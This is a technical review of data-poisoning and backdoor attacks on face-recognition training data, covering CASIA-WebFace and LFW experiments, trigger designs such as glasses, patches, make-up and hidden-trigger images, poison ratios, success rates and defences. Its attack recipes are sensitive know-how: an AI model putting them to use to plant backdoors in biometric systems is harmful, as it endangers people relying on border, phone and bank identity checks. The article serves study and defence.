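# Poisoning attacks on face-recognition training data: the LFW and CASIA experiments and the risks for biometric systems

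## How face recognition is trained and tested, and what poisoning changes

Face recognition software identifies whose face appears in an image. Border gates compare a traveller with a passport photograph, phones check whether the user is the owner, and banks compare a new customer's selfie with an identity card. These systems rely on a neural network that learns to tell people apart by training on a large collection of labelled photographs, called the training set. Data poisoning means altering part of the training set so that the trained network behaves as the attacker wants. In face recognition, the usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the picture contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a coloured square, a pair of glasses or one person's face. Without it, the network may recognise people as well as one trained on unaltered data,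 in which case an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor.

### From photograph to decision

A face-recognition gate runs a photograph through several programs before it opens. In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) built a typical chain of these programs to study backdoors in whole systems. A face detector searches an image of 640 by 640 pixels, draws a box around each face and marks landmarks such as the eyes. An alignment step then shifts, turns and scales the face until the left eye sits 30% of the way across the picture and the right eye 70%, both about a third of the way down. This removes differences in pose that are unrelated to identity. Next, an anti-spoofing step checks that a live person is in front of the camera, not a printed photograph or a replayed video.

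If the face passes, a network called a feature extractor converts the aligned 112-by-112-pixel image into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. An embedding does not identify anyone by itself and is used only for comparison. Two embeddings should point in nearly the same direction if, and only if, the photographs show the same person.

Comparison needs something to compare with, so each user first enrols. The system computes an embedding from the enrolment photograph and stores it as that user's template. When someone later claims to be that user, the system computes a fresh embedding and accepts the claim if the cosine of the angle between the two lists reaches a threshold δ:

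$$\frac{e_{\text{new}}\cdot e_{\text{stored}}}{\lVert e_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert e_{\text{stored}}\rVert}\;\ge\;\delta$$

The operator chooses the threshold δ after training. A higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more legitimate users. Checking a new embedding against a single template is called verification, whereas identification compares it with every template in a database.

Some systems replace the cosine with a second learned step. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) attacked one such system, a Siamese network, in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*. Two identical branches each process one photograph, and further layers turn the difference between their outputs into a probability that both show the same person. The system declares a match if the probability is above 0.5. Poisoning such a network can corrupt the comparison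 step as well as the embedding, so results on Siamese networks are a poor guide to systems that use a plain cosine.

The detector, the anti-spoofing network and the extractor each learn from their own training set, and Le Roux and colleagues planted backdoors in all three kinds of network. Most experiments on CASIA-WebFace and LFW concern the extractor or a classifier built on it.

### Training on known people, use on strangers

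Engineers commonly train an extractor by attaching a classifying layer with one output for each person in the training set, then training the whole network to identify the person in each photograph. A network that keeps this layer does closed-set recognition, which means it can only identify people in the training set. Open-set recognition has to handle people who enrol later, so engineers remove the layer and use the embeddings, as Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) did at test time in *ArcFace*.

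The classifying layer holds one list of weights per person, which acts as a kind of centre for that person's embeddings. Deng and colleagues scale every weight list and every embedding to length 1, so that the layer's score for person *j* depends only on the angle θ<sub>j</sub> between the photograph's embedding and that person's centre. The standard softmax loss converts the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the right person. This loss separates the people in the training set well enough, but Deng and colleagues argue that it does too little to separate strangers, because it does not require embeddings of the same person to lie close together or embeddings of different people to lie far apart.

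A large-margin loss adds that demand by making the training task harder than the real one. ArcFace adds a fixed angle *m* to the angle between a photograph and its own person's centre:

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}},\qquad a=s\cos(\theta_y+m)$$

Here ℓ is the loss for one photograph, *y* is the person named in its label, *a* is that person's score after the margin is applied, and *s* is a scaling constant. Training lowers the average of ℓ over each batch of photographs. Deng and colleagues set *s* to 64 and *m* to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. When *m* is zero, the formula is the softmax loss on scaled vectors.

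Suppose a photograph lies 60 degrees from the right person's centre and 80 degrees from the only rival's. Without a margin, the scores are 64 × cos 60° = 32 for the right person and 64 × cos 80° = 11 for the rival. The probability of the right answer is almost 1, so the loss is close to zero and the network learns almost nothing from this photograph. With the margin, the loss is calculated as if the 60 degrees were nearly 89. The right person's score drops to 1.5, below the rival's 11, and the loss rises to about 9.6. Training now has to bring the photograph within about 51 degrees of the right person's centre just to make the two scores equal. CosFace and SphereFace work on the same principle as ArcFace, but CosFace subtracts its margin from the cosine and SphereFace multiplies the angle.

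The loss pulls each photograph towards the centre of the person named in its label. If an attacker puts a trigger on photographs of many people and labels them all as one person, the loss pulls them all towards that person's centre, and the trigger is the easiest shared feature for the network to learn. A closed-set classifier then names that person whenever it detects the trigger. An open-set system discards the centres before deployment, so a backdoor works there only if the embedding itself has come to depend on the trigger.

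### CASIA-WebFace and LFW

Yi, Lei and colleagues released CASIA-WebFace in *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (2014) because the large face collections of the time were private. CASIA is the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The team took celebrity names from the film website IMDb and downloaded 903,304 images from the pages of 38,423 people. Most gallery photographs show several faces, so the team used software to match faces to names. The software started from each celebrity's main photo, added pictures containing a single face, and assigned the remaining faces by similarity and by the name tags on each picture. People then checked the groups by hand. The team removed 1,043 names that also occur in LFW and everyone with fewer than 15 images, which left 494,414 images of 10,575 people, or about 47 per person.

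Yi and colleagues judged that a small number of wrong labels does no harm to training and might even make the network more robust. That is plausible for accidental errors, which are scattered over thousands of people. But a poisoner's wrong labels can all share one trigger and one target, so the same reasoning does not apply to them, even when there are only a few.

CASIA-WebFace is easily confused with three other datasets. CASIA-FASD and CASIA-SURF are anti-spoofing sets of genuine and fake faces. Researchers use them to train the liveness check, so a poisoning result on either concerns a different network from the one that recognizes faces. WebFace260M is a separate and much larger face-recognition dataset.

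Labeled Faces in the Wild, or LFW, is older and is normally used for testing. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues introduced it in 2007 in the report *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, which describes 13,233 images of 5,749 people. The images came from news articles on the web, and the set includes only faces that a standard face detector found. Of the people in it, 1,680 have two or more images and 4,069 have one. The task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Nobody in the test pairs may appear in the training data, which makes LFW an open-set test by design.

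The final test has 6,000 pairs, 3,000 of the same person and 3,000 of different people, in ten equal parts. Testers fix the threshold and any other settings on nine parts, measure accuracy on the tenth, repeat this for each part and report the mean. For a same-person pair, Huang and colleagues drew a person at random and then two of that person's images. For a different-person pair, they drew two people at random and one image of each. Random strangers seldom look alike, so most of the different-person pairs are easy, and there are too few of them to measure very small error rates. A harder variant, FGLFW, replaces them with 3,000 look-alike pairs picked out by volunteers and workers.

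In *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, Unnervik and Marcel (2022) tested on the same people they trained on. They split each person's CASIA-WebFace images at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, and kept the classifying layer. This is closed-set recognition, whereas most engineers use CASIA-WebFace to build open-set systems, which must also handle people who aren't in the training data. The paper's success rates don't cover that case.

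LFW now does little to distinguish good networks from one another, because their scores are close to the maximum. Trained on CASIA-WebFace, the 2014 network of Yi and colleagues reached 97.73%, and ArcFace, by Deng and colleagues, reached 99.53%. A flawless network would score about 99.9%, because a few same-person pairs in the final test are mislabelled. The *Labeled Faces in the Wild* home page gives their number as six, though its own list has seven. LFW's creators also warn there that the dataset contains very few children, no babies, hardly anyone over 80 and relatively few women, and that they never meant it for vetting commercial products before deployment.

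Recent studies train on more data and test on harder pairs. Le Roux and colleagues trained their extractors on MS1MV2, which has 5.8 million images of 85,000 people by Deng and colleagues' count. They tested on LFW and on four sets that each stress one difficulty. CFP-FP pairs frontal views with profiles, AgeDB and CALFW pair photographs taken years apart, and CPLFW varies the pose. They also used IJB-B, a larger benchmark that let them measure errors at strict thresholds. An even larger training set, the cleaned part of *WebFace260M* (2021), has 42 million faces of 2 million people. The paper estimates that fewer than 10% of the labels are wrong, about the same level it finds in CASIA-WebFace.

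The results of Le Roux and colleagues for three extractors without any poison show how much LFW conceals:

| Extractor | Accuracy on LFW | Accuracy on CPLFW | Same-person pairs rejected on IJB-B when 1 stranger in 1,000 passes | The same, when 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 98.9% | 86.1% | 16.7% | 30.7% |
| MobileFaceNet | 99.6% | 90.3% | 7.3% | 15.3% |
| IRSE50 | 99.8% | 92.5% | 4.7% | 8.2% |

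The best and worst networks differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy on LFW, but on IJB-B the worst rejects more than three times as many rightful users as the best. A poisoned network that keeps its LFW accuracy may therefore have become noticeably worse, or better, at the thresholds a border gate would use, and LFW accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

### What poisoning changes

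Le Roux and colleagues define poisoning with two functions. Take a clean training set of *n* pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an image and *y* its label. The attacker picks a share β of them and replaces each by

$$(x,y)\;\longrightarrow\;\bigl(T(x),\,A(y)\bigr)$$

The trigger function *T* changes the image and the label function *A* changes the label. Everything else, including the network's design, loss and training schedule, can stay as the victim chose it.

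For a trigger in the form of a pattern *t*, the trigger function mixes the pattern into the image:

$$T(x)=(1-M)\otimes x+M\otimes\bigl(\alpha t+(1-\alpha)x\bigr)$$

The mask *M* is 1 for pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, ⊗ multiplies pixel by pixel, and α sets how strongly the pattern shows, with 1 hiding the pixels beneath it. One trigger in the *SoK* experiments is an opaque patch of 15 by 15 pixels in the corner of the face, under 2% of the picture. Another is a faint wave over the whole face with α at 0.3, so a pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern value of 100 becomes 170. A trigger can also be a chosen person's face instead of an overlay. Guo and colleagues did this by replacing one photograph in a training pair with a picture of that person.

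Attacks fall into two families, depending on whether the label function *A* changes a photograph's label. In a poison-label attack, *A* changes the label, typically to that of one target person regardless of the original. Anyone who compares the altered photographs with their names could notice the mismatch. In a clean-label attack, *A* leaves the label unchanged, and the attacker adds the trigger only to photographs that really show the target. This is harder to spot by eye, but the network is also less likely to learn the trigger, since it could recognise those photographs from the face alone.

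Besides planting a backdoor, an attacker can poison a training set to make the network less accurate for everyone, without any trigger. This damage shows up in an ordinary accuracy test if the test is hard enough, and the owner can then refuse to deploy the network. An attacker who plants a backdoor needs the network to pass its tests, because a network that fails them won't be deployed.

In an adversarial-example attack, the attacker leaves training untouched and computes a change to the input that makes a trained network misclassify it. Researchers have used eyeglasses both for this kind of attack and for poisoning. Guo and colleagues describe how Sharif and colleagues in 2016 used full knowledge of a network to optimise a pattern printed on glasses until the network mistook the wearer for someone else. Glasses used as a backdoor trigger can be of any design, because the network learns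 the trigger from the poisoned photographs. Retraining on clean data would remove the backdoor, but the network would still be vulnerable to newly computed adversarial glasses.

### How the experiments keep score

Two error rates describe a verification system in normal use. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Some papers call these the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate. Clean accuracy is how often the system decides correctly on unaltered images. For a closed-set classifier, this is the share of test photographs it names correctly.

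The poison ratio is the share of the training data that is poisoned, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted.

Suppose a company trains an extractor on 2,000 photographs, 20 of each of 100 people. An attacker stamps a small square on 40 photographs of various people and relabels them all as person 7. The company tests the trained extractor on strangers, using 500 same-person pairs and 500 different-person pairs. Investigators then run 200 more comparisons, each between two different strangers who both wear the square.

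| Measure | Invented count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poison ratio, share of all images | 40 of 2,000 | 2% |
| Poison ratio, share of the images labelled person 7 | 40 of 60 | 67% |
| FMR | 5 of 500 different-person pairs accepted | 1% |
| FNMR | 15 of 500 same-person pairs rejected | 3% |
| Clean accuracy | 495 + 485 right decisions of 1,000 | 98% |
| ASR | 180 of 200 triggered pairs accepted | 90% |

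The same attack thus has a poison ratio of 2% or 67%, depending on the denominator, and researchers do not always make clear which one they used. Le Roux and colleagues define β as a share of the training set and give 0.05 for their poison-label attacks and 0.3 for their clean-label attacks on extractors. The clean-label attacks alter photographs of a single person, and no one person supplies 30% of 5.8 million images, so 0.3 presumably means a share of that person's photographs.

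Adding poisoned images instead of replacing clean ones also lowers the ratio, because the training set grows. Unnervik and Marcel copied an impostor's photographs, put the trigger on the copies, relabelled them as the victim and added them to the original set. If the invented attacker had added his 40 images in the same way, the ratio would be 40 of 2,040 instead of 40 of 2,000, a trivial difference. Adding 1,000 images to 2,000 would make it 33% instead of 50%.

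A Siamese network trains on pairs of photographs, so Guo and colleagues report the share of poisoned pairs. 100 photographs can form 4,950 pairs, and each photograph belongs to 99 of them, so altering one photograph, or 1% of the images, could affect 2% of the pairs. A ratio of 0.01 in pairs therefore differs from a ratio of 0.01 in images, and no fixed factor converts one into the other because the relationship depends on which pairs the trainer draws.

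The same ASR can describe very different dangers, depending on who carries the trigger. A one-to-one backdoor lets one chosen impostor pass as one chosen victim, so the ASR counts only that impostor's attempts. An all-to-one backdoor makes everyone who carries the trigger match one identity. In the open-set version that Le Roux and colleagues tested, an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, and the ASR is the false match rate between different people who both wear it, as in the invented example. A master face is a face or trigger that matches many or all enrolled people. This is much harder to achieve, because only the attacker carries the trigger and the enrolled victims are not accomplices.

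An ASR also needs a baseline, because any network, poisoned or not, rates two people as more alike when they have the same large patch on their faces. If a clean version of the invented network accepted 4 of the same 200 pairs, the backdoor would account for 88 of the 90 percentage points. If it accepted 100, the backdoor would account for only 40. An ASR also means little without the threshold δ or the FMR at which the system ran, because raising δ lowers the FMR and can lower the ASR, though it also causes the system to reject more users.

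Finally, the extractor's success rate applies only if the attacker's face reaches the extractor. Le Roux and colleagues calculate a survival rate for the whole system by multiplying the share of triggered faces that the detector finds, the share of those that pass anti-spoofing, and the share of the remaining comparisons that end in a match. If the detector in the invented example found 99% of the triggered faces and the anti-spoofing network passed half of them, the extractor's 90% success rate would give a survival rate of about 45%.

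## Poisoned photographs in classifiers of known people

A closed-set classifier, such as a badge system for the staff of one building, is the simplest face-recognition system to backdoor. The attacker only has to link a trigger to an existing output, and does not have to change how the network compares strangers.

### An insider with five photographs

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a weak attacker, who does not know the network's design or weights, cannot see the rest of the training set and has no control over training. He can only add a few labelled photographs, as a corrupt member of a company's data-collection team could. He chooses a target, such as an executive whose face unlocks most doors, and labels every photograph he adds with that person's name, so all the attacks in the paper are poison-label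 attacks.

The training data came from YouTube Aligned Face, a collection of video frames cropped to the face. Chen and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 100 frames, which left about 600,000 frames of 1,283 people. They split these into a training set, a pool for making poison and a test set of ten frames per person. Most of the experiments used DeepID, a nine-layer network that they trained from scratch. Trained without poison, it classified 97.83% of the test frames correctly. The test was probably easy, because the original collection has only about two videos per person, so many test frames must closely resemble training frames. An attack counted as a success only if the network assigned the target person a probability above 0.85.

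The first trigger was a single photograph of someone other than the target. Chen and colleagues made five copies, shifted the brightness of every pixel at random by up to 5 levels out of 255, and added the copies to the training set under the target's name. After training, they tested the network on the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies. In all ten runs of the experiment, it classified every one of these images as the target, with a confidence of almost 1. Accuracy on ordinary frames stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. Other photographs, used as wrong keys, were never classified as the target.

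Five images in 600,000 is only about 0.0008%, but the attack is narrow. The test images were near-copies of the poisoned ones, so the network only had to memorise one picture. A new photograph of the same impostor, in different light or with the head turned, would differ by far more than 5 levels per pixel, and this experiment does not show that it would trigger the backdoor. The backdoor is therefore better suited to an attacker who can feed a stored file into the system than to one who has to stand in front of its camera.

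### Patterns and glasses that anyone can use

A backdoor that works for many people needs a trigger that can go on any face. Chen and colleagues first blended either a Hello Kitty cartoon or a square of random coloured noise over the whole picture. The strength of the blend is α in the trigger formula given earlier. The attacker can use a low α in the poisoned photographs, where a reviewer might notice the pattern, and a higher α when using the backdoor.

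| Pattern and its α in the poisoned photographs | Poisoned photographs | ASR when α is 0.1 in use | ASR when α is 0.2 | ASR when α is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, 0.02 | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty, 0.02 | 577 | 93.0% | 99.9% | not reported |
| Random noise, 0.2 | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Random noise, 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.2% | 93.2% | 100% |

The network learned the cartoon from much fainter copies than it needed for the noise, but people also notice the cartoon more easily. At an α of 0.2, the cartoon looks like a watermark, while the noise is still hard to notice. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed above 97% in most of these runs and fell to 95.6% in the worst, which used 1,154 photographs with faint cartoons.

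An attacker cannot wear a translucent cartoon overlay in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues used glasses instead. They pasted a picture of purple sunglasses or black-framed reading glasses onto the poisoned photographs. With medium-sized glasses of either kind, 57 poisoned photographs gave an attack success rate of around 90%.

Chen and colleagues then made the glasses faint in training (α = 0.2) and fully opaque in use. With medium purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned photographs still gave a success rate above 90%. The same number gave only 7.25% with large black frames, and 115 gave 22.13% with medium black frames. With 577 photographs, every pair passed 90%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes. The paper's headline claim of over 90% success from around 50 samples is accurate for some of the glasses but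 wrong by a factor of ten for others.

Fifty-seven images are just under 0.01% of 600,000, but each round of training used only 115,470. Some people had many more frames than others, so Chen and colleagues drew 90 frames of each person per round. Their poison counts of 57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154 are almost exactly 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of 115,470, which suggests that they chose the counts as shares of a training round.

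The poisoned share of the target's own images is even larger. An average person in the set has about 470 frames, so 57 added photographs would make up roughly a tenth of the images labeled with the target's name. Each round would include about ten of them among the target's 90 frames. This share makes the 90% attack success rate easier to understand than the overall share of one image in 10,000 does.

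### Real glasses in front of a camera

Chen and colleagues also tested glasses worn by real people. They photographed five friends from five angles, in a pair of black sunglasses and in a pair of red-framed reading glasses, which gave 50 photographs. To test one wearer, they added 20 photographs of the other four to the training set under the target's name, together with up to 180 video frames onto which they had pasted the glasses. They then tested the network on five photographs of the remaining wearer, whose face was not in the training data.

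Each test used five photographs, so the attack success rate (ASR) moves in steps of 20 percentage points. With the sunglasses, two of the five wearers reached an ASR of 100% with 40 poisoned images, half of them real photographs and half edited frames. The other three stayed below 100% even with 200. The reading glasses worked less well. With 80 poisoned images, at least one of each wearer's five photographs fooled the network, an ASR of at least 20%. These runs used faint glasses in the edited frames. Opaque glasses generally worked better, although one wearer of the reading glasses still reached only 40% with 200 poisoned images.

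Chen and colleagues consider even the 20% a severe threat, because every wearer had at least one camera angle that worked. That is reasonable for a door that allows unlimited attempts, but a system that locks or calls a guard after a few failures would stop many of these wearers.

Different glasses never activated the backdoor, so the network had learned to respond to a particular pair rather than to eyewear in general. The classifier would also rarely give a stranger the target's name by chance, because it had 1,283 names to choose from.

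### Poison that reaches only the last layer

Chen and colleagues tested whether a company could dilute poisoned data with clean data of its own. They used VGG-Face, a 38-layer network whose first 37 layers other researchers had trained on 2.6 million images. They treated those images as clean, froze the 37 layers and trained only the final classification layer on the poisoned set.

| Trigger | DeepID, trained from scratch | VGG-Face, last layer only |
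|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 100% with 5 images | 100% with 5 images |
| Hello Kitty, α of 0.05 in training and 0.2 in use | 95.7% with 230 | 92.7% with 1,154 |
| Random noise, α of 0.2 in training and 0.5 in use | 97.4% with 115 | 99.9% with 11 |
| Medium purple sunglasses, opaque throughout | about 90% with 57 | 93.1% with 230 |
| Medium purple sunglasses, faint in training | over 90% with 57 | 95.1% with 1,154 |

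With the clean layers, some triggers needed several times as many poisoned images, while others needed no more than before. The random noise needed fewer, perhaps because a network trained only on clear faces gives all noisy ones similar embeddings, which the last layer can easily link to one name. Real glasses worked about as well as before, and one wearer of the reading glasses reached a 100% success rate with 20 poisoned images.

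In these runs the backdoor is entirely in the last layer, because only that layer was trained on poisoned images. An open-set system would discard that layer and the backdoor with it, so the VGG-Face results provide little evidence about people who enrol later.

Two simpler defences also failed. Counting the images per person did not expose the target, because the counts were already very uneven. Chen and colleagues also computed the average of all training images and discarded the 5% furthest from it. This removed none of the poisoned images when they tested it against the one-photograph attack and the faint glasses.

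### Hiding the poison behind correct labels

All of Chen's poisoned photographs carry wrong names, which could expose them. In *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition*, Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues (2022) studied the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, which doesn't have this weakness. In the paper's example, Colin Powell is the attacker and George W. Bush is the victim.

The attacker starts with a photograph *t* of Bush and a photograph *s̃* of Powell with a small patch on it. He then computes a new image *z* that stays close to *t* in its pixels while solving

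$$\min_z\;\lVert f(z)-f(\tilde s)\rVert_2^2$$

Here *f* is the list of features that a neural network extracts from an image. A person sees *z* as a correctly labeled picture of Bush, but the network extracts from it the features of Powell wearing the patch, so training on *z* makes the network label those features as Bush. The patch appears in none of the poisoned images, and Powell reveals it only when he uses the backdoor.

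This attack requires knowledge that Chen's attacker did not need. The attacker cannot compute *z* without *f*, so he needs the victim's network or a public one with similar features, although Zelenkova and colleagues write that access to the training data is enough.

LFW is normally a test set, but Zelenkova and colleagues used it for training. They chose the few people in it who have many images, including Bush with 530 and Powell with 236. In the two-class version, the network had to separate Bush from Powell and ten other people, who had another 350 images between them. A second version had 12 classes, one per person. The researchers digitally added the patch to Powell's test photographs at a random position.

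The choice of network mattered most. Zelenkova and colleagues trained four designs in two ways, either adjusting all the layers or leaving most of them as they were after training on ImageNet, a collection of images of everyday objects.

| Network | ASR, all layers trained | ASR, most layers frozen | Accuracy, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Inception | 13.2% | 76.4% | 93% |
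| VGG | 8.0% | 29.2% | 96% |
| ResNet | 5.6% | 44.8% | 95% |

The attack worked far better on the frozen versions of the three newer networks than on the fully trained ones. This fits the attack's method, since the attacker tunes the images to one set of features and full training changes those features. AlexNet, a 2012 design, was the exception. Zelenkova and colleagues used the fully trained AlexNet for the rest of their experiments because it was the most vulnerable and they wanted to test their defence in the worst case. The attack success rates they report later are therefore close to an upper limit, and a better network might resist the attack almost completely.

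They then varied the share of Powell's images used to make the poison. The paper misprints the two lowest success rates, which are evidently meant to be 91.4% and 82.8%.

| Share of Powell's 236 images | Approximate number | ASR | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 189 | 100% | 93% |
| 50% | 118 | 95.6% | 85% |
| 30% | 71 | 91.4% | 85% |
| 15% | 35 | 82.8% | 89% |

The paper is inconsistent about which class contained the poisoned photographs. One passage places them in the class of people who are not Bush, and another places them among Bush's own photographs, where the method requires them to be. Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with the amount of poison. It was highest with the most poison, which suggests that ordinary variation between runs explains much of the difference.

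### How often Powell passes as Bush anyway

When a two-class network misidentifies Powell, it labels him as Bush, which counts as a success for the attacker. Zelenkova and colleagues therefore measured how often Powell passed as Bush without the patch. This happened in 30.6% of attempts on clean two-class networks and 31.2% on poisoned ones. With 12 classes, the rates were 21.1% on clean networks and 25.4% on poisoned ones.

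Poisoning thus hardly changed how the network classified Powell's ordinary photographs, as expected of a hidden backdoor. But nearly a third of the success would have occurred without any attack. If 30.6% is the baseline, the backdoor adds about 52 percentage points when 15% of his images are poisoned and 69 when 80% are. A system that confused two particular men at that baseline rate would be too inaccurate to use even without poisoning.

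A better baseline would be patched photographs of Powell on a clean network, because the patch covers part of his face and could itself cause mistakes. Zelenkova and colleagues tested only unpatched photographs on the clean network. Without that baseline, the low figures for the newer networks are also hard to interpret. An ASR of 5.6% on ResNet may be no more than that network's natural error rate.

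### Whether clean-label attacks fail on faces

Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *MakeupAttack*, concluded that clean-label attacks are ineffective on face-recognition models. They attribute this to photographs of one person varying so much in pose, light and expression that a network can miss a faint trigger. They compared their own attack with six others on images of 62 people from PubFig, with 72 images each, and 270 people from VGGFace2, with 500 images each. The two clean-label attacks were SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to the picture, and Refool, which adds a reflection like that of a window.

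| Attack | PubFig: Inception / ResNet-50 / VGG-16 | VGGFace2: Inception / ResNet-50 / VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| SIG (clean-label) | 3% / 14% / 16% | 16% / 32% / 100% |
| Refool (clean-label) | 17% / 26% / 32% | 46% / 59% / 99% |
| WaNet (slight warping of the image) | 20% / 24% / 27% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| BadNets (visible patch) | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| MakeupAttack | 97% / 98% / 92% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

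SIG and Refool, the two clean-label attacks, succeeded almost every time on VGG-16 with the larger dataset, VGGFace2, so the table does not support such a general conclusion. WaNet, which Sun and colleagues do not count as a clean-label attack, failed just as badly as these two on PubFig but worked perfectly on VGGFace2. They attribute WaNet's failure to too little data, which may also have limited SIG and Refool.

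The poison ratio is also a problem. Sun and colleagues set it at 10% of the training set for every attack. As with the clean-label ratio of Le Roux and colleagues, this cannot be a share of the whole set for SIG and Refool, because one person supplies only 1.6% of the PubFig images and 0.4% of those from VGGFace2. It may mean 10% of the target's photographs, which would be about 7 images in PubFig and 50 in VGGFace2, compared with roughly 450 and 13,500 for the attacks that change labels. If so, the comparison mostly shows that attacks work better when they poison more images.

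The AlexNet experiment is a different kind of counterexample, because a clean-label attack on LFW faces reached 100%. But the attack needed a weak network and images that the attacker had computed for it. An attacker can improve the odds in other ways, for instance by choosing which images of the target's class to poison, as *Wicked Oddities* (2025) does. Clean-label attacks on faces therefore seem possible but unreliable, and the outcome seems to depend on the network and the amount of poison.

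### Make-up as a trigger

MakeupAttack changes the labels of the poisoned photographs and uses make-up as the trigger, which is meant to look natural and so escape notice. A generator network takes the make-up style from a reference photograph and applies it to a face. Sun and colleagues match each photograph they poison with the reference that shares the most statistical information with it, so that the make-up varies across the poisoned photographs. To activate the backdoor, they apply only the reference they had used most often.

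Sun and colleagues train the generator and the face classifier in turns. At intervals, they use the current classifier to adjust the generator until the features of its made-up faces are closer to those of the target's genuine photographs. They then replace the poison in the training set with new versions. The adjustment uses the classifier's internal features, and the attacker must be able to swap images during training. The attack therefore needs more access than the black-box setting they describe, in which the attacker can only query the model and poison data. The extra access made little difference, however. When the poison stayed fixed from the start, the average attack success rate was 95.4% on PubFig and 99.7% on VGGFace2, compared with 96.0% and 99.8% for the full method.

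The poisoned networks averaged 89.4% accuracy on clean photographs from PubFig and 98.4% on those from VGGFace2, within half a percentage point of the unpoisoned networks. The attack also evaded several standard defences, including STRIP, which overlays other pictures on a suspicious input and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that behave abnormally, could not erase the backdoor without reducing accuracy on clean photographs.

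Two conditions limit how far these success rates apply to a real camera. The first is the amount of poison. With 10% of all images relabelled as one person, about 87% of the pictures under the target's name in PubFig would be fakes, and about 97% in VGGFace2, so anyone who opened the target's folder would see many different people in make-up. The second is that software applied the make-up in both the poison and the test photographs. The experiments did not test whether an impostor could reproduce the style closely enough on skin, under the lighting at a real gate. Chen's results with worn glasses varied widely from person to person, which is a reason to expect lower success rates with real make-up.

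### Adding noise to suspicious photographs

Zelenkova and colleagues designed their defence, BA-BAM, to keep poisoned photographs, because deleting them reduces the training data, which is a problem when a person has few images. Adding random noise to a photograph may mask the poison while leaving some of the face to learn from.

The first defence tested added noise to every photograph of Bush. This reduced the attack success rate to zero but left the network with an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. BA-BAM therefore uses a separate network to detect poisoned images and adds noise only to those it flags. It adds more noise to images that are further from the average image of their class, on the assumption that poison makes an image unusual. A clean photograph flagged by mistake should therefore receive less noise.

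The detector was right more than 99% of the time on the LFW images. It did almost as well when trained on pictures of everyday objects as when trained on faces, so it seems to recognise traces of the poisoning method rather than anything about the people. Zelenkova and colleagues made the training poison and the test poison by the same hidden-trigger method, so these tests don't show that the detector would find pasted glasses, which leave different traces.

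With the best noise setting, the ASR fell from 100% to at most 20%, while accuracy dropped by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Even without a trigger, the network misclassified Powell as Bush in 21% to 31% of attempts, so the defence may have removed the backdoor altogether and left only ordinary classification errors. Zelenkova and colleagues chose the noise level by manually adding noise to images they knew to be poisoned, so those trials assumed a perfect detector.

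### Asking vision-language models to find the trigger

A general-purpose image model might avoid the detector's dependence on one kind of poison. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tried this with Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1, five vision-language models that take an image and a written question and answer in words. They asked each model to look for stickers, unnatural make-up, accessories that seemed pasted in, and grainy noise. They counted an image as poisoned if at least three models reported something suspicious.

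The test covered 100 images from each collection. In LFW, the vote flagged all 17 poisoned images and one of the 83 clean ones. In PubFig, it flagged all ten poisoned images and five of the 90 clean ones. The individual models differed widely. On PubFig, Claude Sonnet 4 missed three of the ten poisoned images and flagged almost half of the clean ones. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on either face collection, so it was more accurate than the vote.

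Seventeen images are too few to establish a detection rate of 100%. A detector that missed one poisoned image in ten would still catch all 17 about one time in six. The make-up was also simpler than in MakeupAttack. Wahida and colleagues blended a preset pattern into parts of the face instead of using the trained generator that adapts make-up to each picture. Their result therefore does not show that the models would catch the original attack.

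After detection comes correction. Wahida and colleagues take a classifier trained only on clean images and change the suspicious photograph in small steps until the classifier gives the right name:

$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\bigl[x_k-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\mathcal L(f(x_k),y)\bigr)\bigr]$$

In this formula, *y* is the person's true name and 𝓛 measures how far the output of the classifier *f* is from *y*. Each step shifts every pixel by a small amount η in the direction that lowers 𝓛, and Proj keeps each pixel within a fixed limit of its original value. The final limit is 5% above the largest change that any flagged image needs in a trial run without a tight limit.

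The correction restored the right name for every poisoned image, but the procedure almost guarantees this. It is an adversarial-example attack used for the owner's benefit, and for LFW the limit on changes was 0.66 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Changes that large can push nearly any photograph towards nearly any name, whether or not a trigger is present. The 100% result therefore does not show that the trigger has gone. The direct test would be to train a new network on the corrected photographs and measure its ASR.

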